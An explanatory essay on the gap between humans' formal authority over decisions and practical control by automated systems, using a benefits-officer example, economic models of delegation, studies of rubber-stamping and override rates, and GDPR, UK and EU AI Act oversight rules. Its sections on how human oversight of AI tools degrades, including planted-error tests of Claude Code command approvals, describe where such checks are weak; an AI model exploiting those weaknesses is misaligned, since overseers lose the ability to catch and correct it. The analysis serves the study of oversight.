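# Formal human authority over decisions and practical control by automated systems

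## What is the difference between the right to decide and control of the decision?

A person has formal authority over a decision when law, a contract or an organisation's rules recognise that person's right to make or overturn it. Practical control is effective power over the outcome, whoever holds the right. The same person usually has both, but they can be separated when someone or something else does the work that determines the outcome. Public bodies and companies now use automated decision systems for welfare claims, visas, credit and hiring. These systems are software that makes decisions or produces the scores, rankings and recommendations that go into them. Many laws and professional codes respond by reserving certain decisions for a human being, which settles who has formal authority but not who or what has practical control.

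*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who holds the information. None of the paper's examples involve computers. Shareholders have formal power over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives in turn often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, approving them without judging them independently.

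Suppose software in a welfare office scores each claim for the risk of error or fraud and recommends paying or refusing it. A benefits officer may reject any recommendation, no payment or refusal leaves the office without her approval, and her name is on every letter. She has 400 claims to clear in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. A claim may contain bank statements, a tenancy agreement and a doctor's letter. If she opens none of them and follows every recommendation, a change in the score would change her decision even if the evidence stayed the same, while a change in the evidence would make no difference unless it changed the score. All 400 decisions are legally hers, and she could have rejected any recommendation, but the system determined every outcome.

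Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise fully automated process that includes a person as a rubber stamp. One of his examples is a border officer who receives the names of passengers whom software has selected for a search. He argues that officers can in theory ignore a name, but in practice they do what the algorithm suggests. He also cites an estimate from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, though this estimate concerns ordinary passport control. His claim that officers follow up every lead is based on conversations with people who know the field, not on a count of cases.

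### Where a system enters the decision

The benefits officer's system gives her a score and a recommendation, but software can shape an outcome at several other points, some well before a person looks at anything.

The earliest point of control is the choice of which cases a person sees. If 2,000 claims arrive overnight, the software might pay 1,600 of them at once and send the officer the 400 it scores as risky. She has the final say on those 400 but cannot review the rest, including any claims the software has underpaid. EU legislation sets up a similar filter for visitors who need no visa. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) explains that the ETIAS travel authorisation system issues a permit automatically when its database checks produce no hit, and national officials handle only the hits. That filter favours the applicant, but a filter in recruitment may do the opposite,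 because a manager cannot hire someone whose application never reached the shortlist. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a paper on EU data protection law, argues that automation early in a process can foreclose later outcomes even when a person has genuine input at the end, and that focusing on the last step tends to hide this.

Ranking leaves every case in the pile but changes the order in which the officer reads them. If the officer reads carelessly late in the day or goes home with claims unopened, the ranking determines whose claims are affected. Sorting cases into risk bands similarly changes how much attention each case gets. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, used a "visa streaming" tool that put applicants into three risk levels, partly based on nationality, and officials gave each application more or less scrutiny accordingly. When campaigners challenged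 the tool in court, the Home Office answered that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". This was true in the narrow sense, but how closely an official examines a file plainly affects what the official finds. Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were refused more often. It is hard to say how much of that came from the tool, because the Home Office withdrew it before a hearing and its full details remain unknown.

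A score influences a decision more subtly, because somebody has to choose what it measures. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that authority often begins before any final decision, when need is turned into a predicted cost or merit into a score. If the benefits software predicts the chance of a later overpayment, a claimant with irregular working hours will look risky even if fully entitled. The officer can dispute the score, but she is less likely to notice that she has been assessing the risk of overpayment when the law requires her to assess entitlement. Software can also supply the single fact on which a decision depends. Palmiotto describes two sisters in Canada who lost their refugee status after a tribunal concluded that they were Kenyan and not Somali. The tribunal made the decision, but the main evidence against the sisters was a photo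 comparison produced by facial recognition software.

A system that makes recommendations proposes an answer and often gives reasons for it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to companies that take advice from commercial language models, and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. He adds that the organisation may not control the recommendations either, because the vendor's training limits what the model will recommend, and business customers can adjust prompts and workflows only within those limits. Park compared versions of one openly available model before and after the training that fits a model to its vendor's values, and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate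 reason to. His scenarios were invented management dilemmas, so the size of the effect in a real office is unknown. Still, a benefits department that bought such a system could have formal authority over its policy even though the vendor's training had determined part of it.

A default makes one answer easier to give than the other. The Home Office runs a tool called IPIC that recommends immigration cases for action. According to the campaign group Privacy International, which obtained documents about it, officials must write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. According to the Home Office, as quoted by the ICO (the UK's data protection regulator), IPIC only gives recommendations, staff may accept or reject each one, and there are no targets for either. Both accounts can be right, because an official can be entirely free to reject recommendations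 and still have to spend extra time on every rejection. A one-minute note would take the benefits officer 60 of the 72 seconds she has for the claim.

Finally, the system may act unless somebody stops it. The day's payments and refusals go out at five o'clock, and before then the officer can hold back any she has doubts about. The default becomes the decision in every case she doesn't stop, so her job has changed from deciding cases to choosing which decisions to stop.

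### A gate and a switch

The usual terms describe that change by where the person stands. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think these spatial terms obscure more than they reveal, and replace them with a causal test of what happens when the person is removed. If the process can no longer produce a decision, the person's role was constitutive, like a gate. If the process by default still reaches a decision, but the person could have prevented or altered it, the role was corrective, like a switch.

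Baum and Laux see a difference in kind where a widely used ten-level scale of automation has a single step up, from "the computer acts if the human approves" to "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time". When the officer falls ill, an office that needs her approval pays nobody, while an office that gives her a veto still pays or refuses everyone on schedule.

Control means influence over which decision is made, so the gatekeeper does not have more of it just because no decision can be made without her. The officer who approves all 400 recommendations unread is a necessary cause of 400 outcomes but has had no influence on what was decided. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who must click "approve" every time may provide no oversight at all, and that a well-prepared supervisor outside the chain may provide more.

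Suppose the system processes all 400 claims and the officer spends her eight hours on 20 that she picks herself. She then has 24 minutes for each, enough to read the doctor's letter and telephone the landlord. If she finds that the software misreads irregular wages, and has the power to change or suspend the rule, she can affect every similar claim from then on. Baum and Laux also count such later correction as on-the-loop involvement, along with setting limits in advance on what the system may do, but neither helps a claimant who has already been sent a refusal.

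What a person can do when asked to approve a decision matters as much as the time available. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) borrows a test from computability theory. A system puts a "real query" to a person only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and halting the process does not count as an output. In the paper's example, a route planner that shows one route, which the driver can take or ignore, leaves the driver with "trivial monitoring". If the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one, the driver completes the computation, which the paper calls "endpoint action". If it keeps asking questions, such as when the driver needs to arrive and whether anyone else is coming, and may end by suggesting the train, the driver shapes the result throughout. The paper calls this "involved interaction".

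By the computational test, an officer who can only approve or block a recommended payment is a trivial monitor, even though every payment needs her click. Chiodo and colleagues would therefore place her on the loop, while Baum and Laux, who always count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, would place her in it. The causal test is more useful for sorting arrangements, and the terms here follow it, but it misses how much of the answer the person can write, which the computational test captures. The computational test slightly understates the officer's power, since blocking a payment affects the claimant. But that power only lets her stop a payment, not award the sum she thinks correct.

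Supervision is still not the better arrangement in general, since the officer with 20 files has left 380 people to the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, and adds that it degrades into rubber-stamping under high throughput, which suggests that the ranking depends on the caseload. For Baum and Laux, a supervisor counts as an overseer only with systematic preparation and a real opportunity to intervene. They note that watching a process from outside demands vigilance without the engagement that comes from doing the work. They also worry that a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for years may lose independence and come to judge risk by the system's standards, even when overriding it.

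One person can hold both positions. A driver may have to enter the destination before the car sets off (a gate) and be able to take the wheel on the way (a switch). Positions also shift with habit. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user's permission before each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a company study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps than newcomers and interrupted more often, relying less on the gate and more on the switch. Whether this gave them more or less control depends on whether they interrupted at the right moments, which a count of interruptions can't show.

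### Why agreement proves little

The example stipulated that the officer is a rubber stamp, but this would be hard for an outsider to tell from how often she agrees with the system or how quickly she works. Suppose the system is right about 95% of claims, so that 20 of the day's 400 recommendations are wrong. An officer who judges every claim correctly will still agree with the system 380 times. Her average of 72 seconds per claim also proves little, because she might spend half a minute on each of 360 plain cases and seven and a half minutes on each of the other 40.

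A high rate of agreement can also mean that no review took place. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that users who merely comply with an accurate system may perform well without showing this ability. A respectable override rate (the share of cases in which the person departs from the system's output) is not much better evidence of it. Suppose a second officer also rejects 20 of the 400 recommendations she receives each day, but picks them at random. Her override rate is 5%, the same as the first officer's. On average, she will catch one of the software's 20 errors and overturn 19 correct recommendations, leaving 38 wrong decisions where the software alone would have made 20.

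An officer who has the right to decide also controls the decision if she disagrees with the system when it is wrong, rather than when it is right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer has to distinguish the cues that mark a bad output from the rest. A log of approvals is not enough to measure this. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person's first view already matches the advice, an observer cannot tell reliance from independent agreement. One remedy is to have the officer record a judgement before the recommendation appears. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) then counts only the cases where her first answer differed from the system's, and compares how often she switched when the system was right and when it was wrong.

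Where nobody has recorded a first answer, the same paper uses a comparison group that saw no advice. If 60% of officers working alone reach the right answer on claims the system gets wrong, but only 20% of those who see its recommendation do, the advice has moved 40 of a possible 60 percentage points, an acceptance rate of two-thirds for bad advice. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court rulings against parties who had never answered the claim. Reviewers with an AI assistant often agreed with it, and they followed some wrong recommendations on cases that unassisted reviewers would have got right. But they were still checking its advice. They caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

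A more direct method is to plant errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the assistant's requests to run a command. Like the officer's figure, this is ambiguous, because most of the commands are probably routine and safe. Users are evidently capable of saying no, since they reject 39% of the assistant's plans. A research vendor tested the approvals by swapping one request for a plainly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful than a developer with something to lose. Even so, the test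 gives evidence of whether people would stop a dangerous command, which the 97% alone does not.

An office that cannot run experiments can still examine how its approvals were made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking reviewers for written reasons when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes examining the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spend, their training and their freedom to refuse approval. It also warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight. For the benefits officer, the most informative files would be claims that the system got wrong and she approved, which a colleague would reread without seeing the score. Somebody would also have to check a sample of the 1,600 claims that the software paid without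 her, because testing her judgement does not cover claims she never saw.

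## Why does control pass to the system while the person keeps the right to decide?

A careful officer can reasonably approve recommendations without reading them, because reading takes time and a good system makes few mistakes. Aghion and Tirole modelled this choice for human organisations, and later writers on AI have used their model.

A principal, such as a chief executive, has formal authority over the choice of a project. An agent, such as a division manager, looks into the possible projects and recommends one. At the start, neither knows which projects are good. Each can make an effort to find out, and then learns either everything about the projects or nothing. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. At least one project would be very bad for each of them, so a person who has learnt nothing prefers no project to a guess.

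If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite option and gains B. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice serves her. She accepts because αB is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The agent therefore controls a share (1 − E)e of decisions, although the principal has the right to overrule him on every one.

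Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her inquiry. She does best by inquiring up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E).

The left side is smaller than B because she would have received αeB on average by accepting the agent's proposal without looking at anything, so inquiry adds only the difference.

If the benefit is 1 and inquiry costs E²/2, the condition becomes E = 1 − eα. When the agent finds a project half the time (e = 0.5) and its choices are worth 80% as much to the principal as her own (α = 0.8), she sets E at 0.6. The agent then controls 20% of decisions, and her payoff after costs is 0.58. When the agent always finds a project (e = 1) and its choices are worth 95% as much as her own (α = 0.95), she sets E at 0.05. The agent then controls 95% of decisions, and her payoff is about 0.951, compared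 with 0.95 if she never looked.

The better the agent, the less reason the principal has to check its work. In the second case, all her checking adds about a thousandth to her payoff, so she is not being negligent, and she is much better off than when she had more control. Being more diligent would go against her own interest.

### Where software differs from a subordinate

Putting software in the agent's place extends the model, and Park makes the same extension. The benefits officer becomes the principal, e is the chance that the system has a useful answer, and α is how well its answer serves her purposes. Her side of the calculation still applies well, but the agent's side doesn't.

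In the original model, the agent needs motivation. His effort satisfies (1 − E)b = g′(e), where b is his private benefit from getting his favourite project and g is now his own cost of effort, so he works harder when the principal interferes less. A principal who loses control therefore gains a subordinate with more initiative. Software doesn't work harder when nobody checks it, so an officer who stops reading claims saves time but doesn't get better recommendations.

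The officer may also be unable to tell when the system has no good basis for its answer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent admits when he has found nothing, because a blind choice could hurt him too. A scoring system will usually produce a score even for a claim unlike any it has processed before, and that score may look the same as any other. The officer also has to estimate α, which the model takes as known. Suppose the system always gives an answer, and she believes that α is 0.95 when it is really 0.8. She sets E at 0.05 instead of the optimal 0.2, which lowers her payoff by only about 0.01, so she could make this mistake for a long time without noticing.

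The model does leave an uninformed principal one way to use her authority. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if some projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve any proposal until the agent shows that it won't. The officer could likewise refuse to sign any rejection that comes without the document that contradicts the claim. This works only if checking the document takes much less work than deciding the claim from scratch.

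### Overload, urgency and measurement

Aghion and Tirole also discuss other causes that move control to a subordinate while the principal keeps formal authority, the most familiar of which is overload. If the principal supervises m identical subordinates and her cost depends on her total effort, the example gives E = (1 − eα)/m. A subordinate who received 0.6 of her attention when he was the only one receives 0.06 when there are ten, and his share of control rises from 20% to 47%. The officer with 400 claims and a programmer who runs ten AI agents at once are both overloaded in this way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the management term "span of control" to this problem and says it is crucial to establish how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue.

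In the model, a firm does best when it overloads its managers somewhat, because subordinates take more initiative when their boss is too busy to interfere. This argument doesn't apply to software, which has no initiative to encourage. An office that overloads its reviewers may save on wages, but it can't claim that less oversight makes the system perform better.

Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the principal can start checking only once a proposal arrives, and every day of checking is a day without the project. If she begins with roughly a one-in-ten chance per day of finding the right answer, and ignores interest, checking is worth starting only if the project will last more than 40 days when α = 0.8, or more than 190 days when α = 0.95. If the project is shorter, she approves it at once. Many automated decisions leave far less time, such as a payment run that closes at five o'clock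 or a coding assistant that sits idle until its user approves a command.

People who use AI agents describe much the same calculation. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), they said their checking depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One became more careful after an AI cited a nonexistent article, which in the model means a lower estimate of α. Another spoke of falling behind others who use the tools, so competition can create urgency even without a deadline. These are self-reports, and people may check less than they think.

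Better performance measurement also shifts control. If a firm can measure a manager's results, it can pay him for good ones. He then searches harder for good projects, and his boss has less reason to supervise him. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where the head office ran mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, while it was closely involved in high-technology businesses whose results were harder to measure. Bonuses don't motivate software, but developers can tune it against a measured error rate, and a department that sees a low rate has less reason to check individual files. However, the measure may cover only some of the errors. A benefits office will probably learn of many overpayments, because it tries to recover the money, but a wrongful refusal may never reach its statistics if the claimant doesn't appeal.

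Adding a second principal to check decisions can make it less likely that anyone is informed, because when principals share the benefit of a good decision, each is tempted to leave the checking to the other. In the example with e = 0.5 and α = 0.8, two principals who each receive half the benefit set E at about 0.23. The chance that at least one of them is informed is 41%, compared with 60% for one principal who receives all of it. The result depends on how quickly checking gets harder as a principal does more of it. If each can easily do a certain amount and very little beyond that, two principals will find more than one would alone.

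### What it takes to keep a person looking

The benefits officer is only loosely a principal. She works for a department, claimants bear most of the harm from her mistakes, and her own stake in a correct decision may be small. Her employer therefore has to consider how to give her enough reason to check.

One way to preserve a person's incentive to search for a good choice is to give them the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's roles, making an organisation the principal and a person the agent. It adds an AI that finds the organisation's preferred choice with a fixed probability and without effort. The organisation gives final authority to either the person or the AI. If the AI can overrule the person, they may "fall asleep at the wheel" because they have less reason to search.

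Suppose the AI finds the answer half the time. Suppose also that the organisation gets 90% as much value from the person's favourite choice as from its own, and the person gets half as much value from the organisation's favourite as from his own. The results below assume the quadratic cost of effort that Athey and colleagues use for illustration.

| Arrangement | Person's chance of finding an answer | Organisation's payoff |
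|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0.9 |
| AI advises, person decides | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AI decides, person fills the gaps | 0.5 | 0.725 |

Here a mediocre AI does harm even though it is free, because the person's effort falls by more than the AI contributes. The organisation would gain from giving the AI the final word only if the AI found the answer at least about 89% of the time. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even an "antagonistic" one whose bias the person dislikes and will work to avoid. If the AI is perfect, the organisation should let it decide.

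The argument is strongest for people who care about getting their own way, such as a manager hiring for her own team. A benefits officer gains little when her view of a claim prevails, so keeping the right to decide may not motivate her much. A deliberately unreliable system would also make mistakes that harm claimants, whom the model leaves out. The basic assumption about effort has some experimental support. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. However, people also gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement.

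The employer could instead pay for accuracy, but this becomes expensive as the system improves. Suppose the officer earns a reward R per correct decision and the system errs with probability p. Her checking makes a difference only when the system is wrong. If effort e catches a share e of the errors and costs her e²/2, she will choose e = Rp. For her to catch half of the errors, the reward must be 5 when the system errs on 10% of claims, 50 when it errs on 1%, and 500 when it errs on 0.1%. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Under any scheme that pays only for observed accuracy, including random spot checks and bonuses for passing a threshold, the pay needed to sustain a given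 effort grows without limit as the system's error rate approaches zero.

Their remedy is to plant errors and pay the officer for catching them. If the office falsifies 5% of recommendations and pays a bonus of 10 for each one she corrects, she will choose e = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 however accurate the system is. This works only if she cannot tell planted errors from ordinary claims. The model leaves out professional pride and concern for claimants, which may keep some officers reading even when pay alone would not.

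An employer may also decide that careful work is no longer worth paying for. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. Suppose careful work always succeeds and takes effort equivalent to 10 in pay, while passable work succeeds 90% of the time and takes effort equivalent to 6. A firm that pays only for success must offer at least 40 to get careful work, because the extra effort of 4 raises the worker's chance of being paid by only 10 percentage points. If AI reduces the effort to 8 and 2, the firm must offer at least 60, although both kinds of work have become easier. It may then redesign the job around passable work and lower the pay. The officer's employer could likewise keep her signature on every letter but stop paying for the reading she does before signing.

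Employer and worker can also want different amounts of checking. In an illustration from *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, so some checks are worthwhile for the institution but not for the worker. In the paper's model, a worker does best by delegating everything or nothing, so a slight improvement in the AI can move a worker from doing all the work to delegating all of it. Workers who are poor at spotting errors then check little. The workers in the model are fully rational, so the result doesn't depend on the automation bias that psychologists measure in experiments.

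### The cost of disagreeing

Examining a case takes the officer effort. In many offices, disagreeing with the system adds a further burden, as it reportedly does for Home Office staff who reject an IPIC recommendation.

A form or procedure can make it more work to disagree with a system than to accept its result. According to the help pages of Ohio SACWIS, the state's child-welfare case system, a caseworker who accepts the calculated risk level selects "No" to an override, and the other fields switch off. A caseworker who wants a different level must write a detailed reason before anyone can approve the review, and can move the level only one step up or down. In California, San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *LS/CMI General/Override Procedure* (2019) requires officers to email a supervisor with a justification and wait for approval only if they disagree with an offender's risk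 score.

Such rules discourage arbitrary or prejudiced overrides and leave a record that others can review, but they also reduce the officer's incentive to examine claims. In the earlier example with e = 1 and α = 0.95, suppose the recommendation is worthless to the officer on 5% of claims and exactly what she would choose on the rest. If the burden of each override equals half the benefit she gets from a correct decision, her best E falls from 0.05 to 0.025. If it equals the whole benefit, she has no reason to open a file.

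Rejecting a recommendation exposes an officer to blame as well as paperwork. If she follows one that turns out badly, she can point to the system, but if she rejects a good one, she has to explain herself alone. Legal liability may add to the pressure to follow the system, but fear of criticism can be enough.

Bail decisions in Kentucky offer some evidence. Judges there could already hear whether a points checklist rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off, although the risk calculation had not changed. Judges could override the recommendation by telling a court officer a few words, such as "flight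 risk", so paperwork can hardly explain the effect. Albright attributes it to judges facing less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation. But Albright did not observe blame directly, and some judges may have deferred to the legislature instead.

In either case the judges kept their formal authority, but whoever set the cut-off between the recommended outcomes gained some practical control. The legislature set it at 14 points. Albright calculates that, with the same checklist and predictions, a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

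Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This fits the idea that people follow a system more closely when they fear blame, but detention is often the politically safer choice for a judge facing voters, even without an algorithm's recommendation.

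## What do laws that reserve decisions to people require?

Legislators regulate things an inspector could check, such as whether a person took part, what training she had and who is legally answerable, because they can't easily regulate how carefully an official thinks. Most laws that reserve decisions to people use one of four techniques. They limit decisions by software alone, require that a person be able to oversee the software, reserve the decision to someone with particular qualifications or evidence, or declare that a computer's output counts as an official's decision.

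*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessments in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions, which Green ranks as the least demanding approach. Fourteen stress that a person keeps discretion, including all ten on risk assessments. Only seven, two of them laws or bills, require the person's part to be "meaningful". Green found the documents through searches and earlier literature, so they are not a representative sample, and they predate the final text of the EU's AI Act and all the US state laws described below.

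### Limits on solely automated decisions

The model for most of those 20 is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

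An organisation can avoid these rules if its decisions are not "solely" automated. The benefits office in the earlier example could give its officer an approve button and 72 seconds per claim. Green points out that any nominal human involvement is enough on a literal reading, which gives organisations a reason to add some. Regulators don't accept that reading, but they have to find out what the officer does before they can apply their own. Green adds that a person usually already makes the final decision in courts and child welfare, so the restriction doesn't cover many of the most disputed systems.

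The right to human intervention also protects claimants less than its name suggests, because they have to know about it and use it after a refusal has already harmed them. Suppose the office openly automates its 400 decisions and refuses 100 claims, and five of the refused claimants ask for a human review. Even if the reviewer handles those five perfectly, the system has determined the other 395 outcomes.

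In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission's wording appears in the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. That wording turned the right into a permission, under which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" where one of the same three exceptions applied. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) to this move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

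The Commission's change to the contract exception would probably have mattered more. The exception would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, a lender that could employ a loan officer has some difficulty arguing that automation is necessary for the loan, and the Commission's text would have removed that difficulty.

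The member states resisted, and a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restored the right "not to be subject" to such decisions. It kept the point about contracts only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide interpretation but does not bind like an article. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026), who favours looser rules, regrets losing what he considers the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. A lender could still cite the recital, so the clarification may have some effect.

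The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's bulletin of 24 November, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the institutions agree on a text, the original Article 22 remains the law.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The officer's risk score is an example of profiling.

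Article 22C of the UK GDPR allows organisations to make significant decisions solely by automated means if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This moves the UK away from the countries that Green lists as prohibiting such decisions by default, such as Kenya and Argentina, and towards those that permit them with protections, such as Brazil.

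Article 22B keeps the ban for decisions that use sensitive data, unless the person explicitly consents, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. If the benefits score draws on a letter from the claimant's doctor, the office has to meet one of these conditions or show that its officer's involvement is meaningful. It therefore still has a reason to keep a token reviewer. That reason is weaker for decisions without sensitive data, because the office may automate them openly, but a reviewer whose involvement passed as meaningful would still free it from the four safeguards.

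The same Act has different rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold the safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is stronger than the ordinary rule in one respect, because the person affected doesn't have to ask for the decision to be reconsidered. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. If an analyst could have rejected any of 400 outputs but looked at none, none of the 400 would count as entirely automated.

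### Duties to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates how people supervise a system, but mostly leaves open whether a person or the system makes the decision. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 covers the system's design, which is the responsibility of the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name). Article 26 covers the duties of the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

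Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

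| What Article 14(4) requires the overseer to be able to do | How a benefits office could comply in form |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Supply a manual and a dashboard, but no time to read them |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output | Show a warning at login, which the officer clicks away |
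| (c) Interpret the output correctly | List the main factors behind each score, without the documents that might contradict them |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Provide a reject button that demands a written explanation |
| (e) Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Provide a button that stops every payment, so that using it for one doubtful claim delays thousands of others |

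A regulator could object that paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective and that none of this makes it so. But the provider could reply that it supplied every tool on the list and that the office set the caseload.

Green found that policies requiring "meaningful" involvement suggest three components. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. Article 14 turns the first two into fairly concrete design requirements. For the third, it requires only that the system help the overseer remain aware of over-reliance. An officer who knows she relies too much on the score may still lack the time to open the bank statements.

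Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks make it harder for each reviewer to leave the work to the other. An organisation could comply in form by having the second person confirm a screen that already shows the first person's approval. The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

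Article 26 contains the deployer's side of the arrangement:

- Paragraph 1 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use.
- Paragraph 2 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support.
- Paragraph 3 leaves it free to organise its own staff and resources for that oversight.
- Paragraph 4 makes it responsible for relevant and sufficiently representative input data, where it controls the data.
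- Paragraph 5 requires it to monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk covered by the Act.
- Paragraph 6 requires it to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.
- Paragraphs 7 to 9 require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, public authorities to register their use, and deployers to use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment they have to make.
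- Paragraph 10 restricts police searches that identify people from recorded biometric data, and forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the output.
- Paragraphs 11 and 12 require deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, and to cooperate with the authorities.

The most useful words for the officer with 400 claims are "necessary support" in paragraph 2, which could reasonably include enough time to examine a case. But neither article sets a maximum caseload or requires anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors. An office could appoint a trained officer, give her written authority to reject any score, and keep every log, but still leave her with 72 seconds per claim.

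A provider may also argue that its product isn't high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This gives companies a reason to describe a ranking tool as preparation for a human decision. The exemption does not apply to listed systems that profile people, so it shouldn't cover the benefits score.

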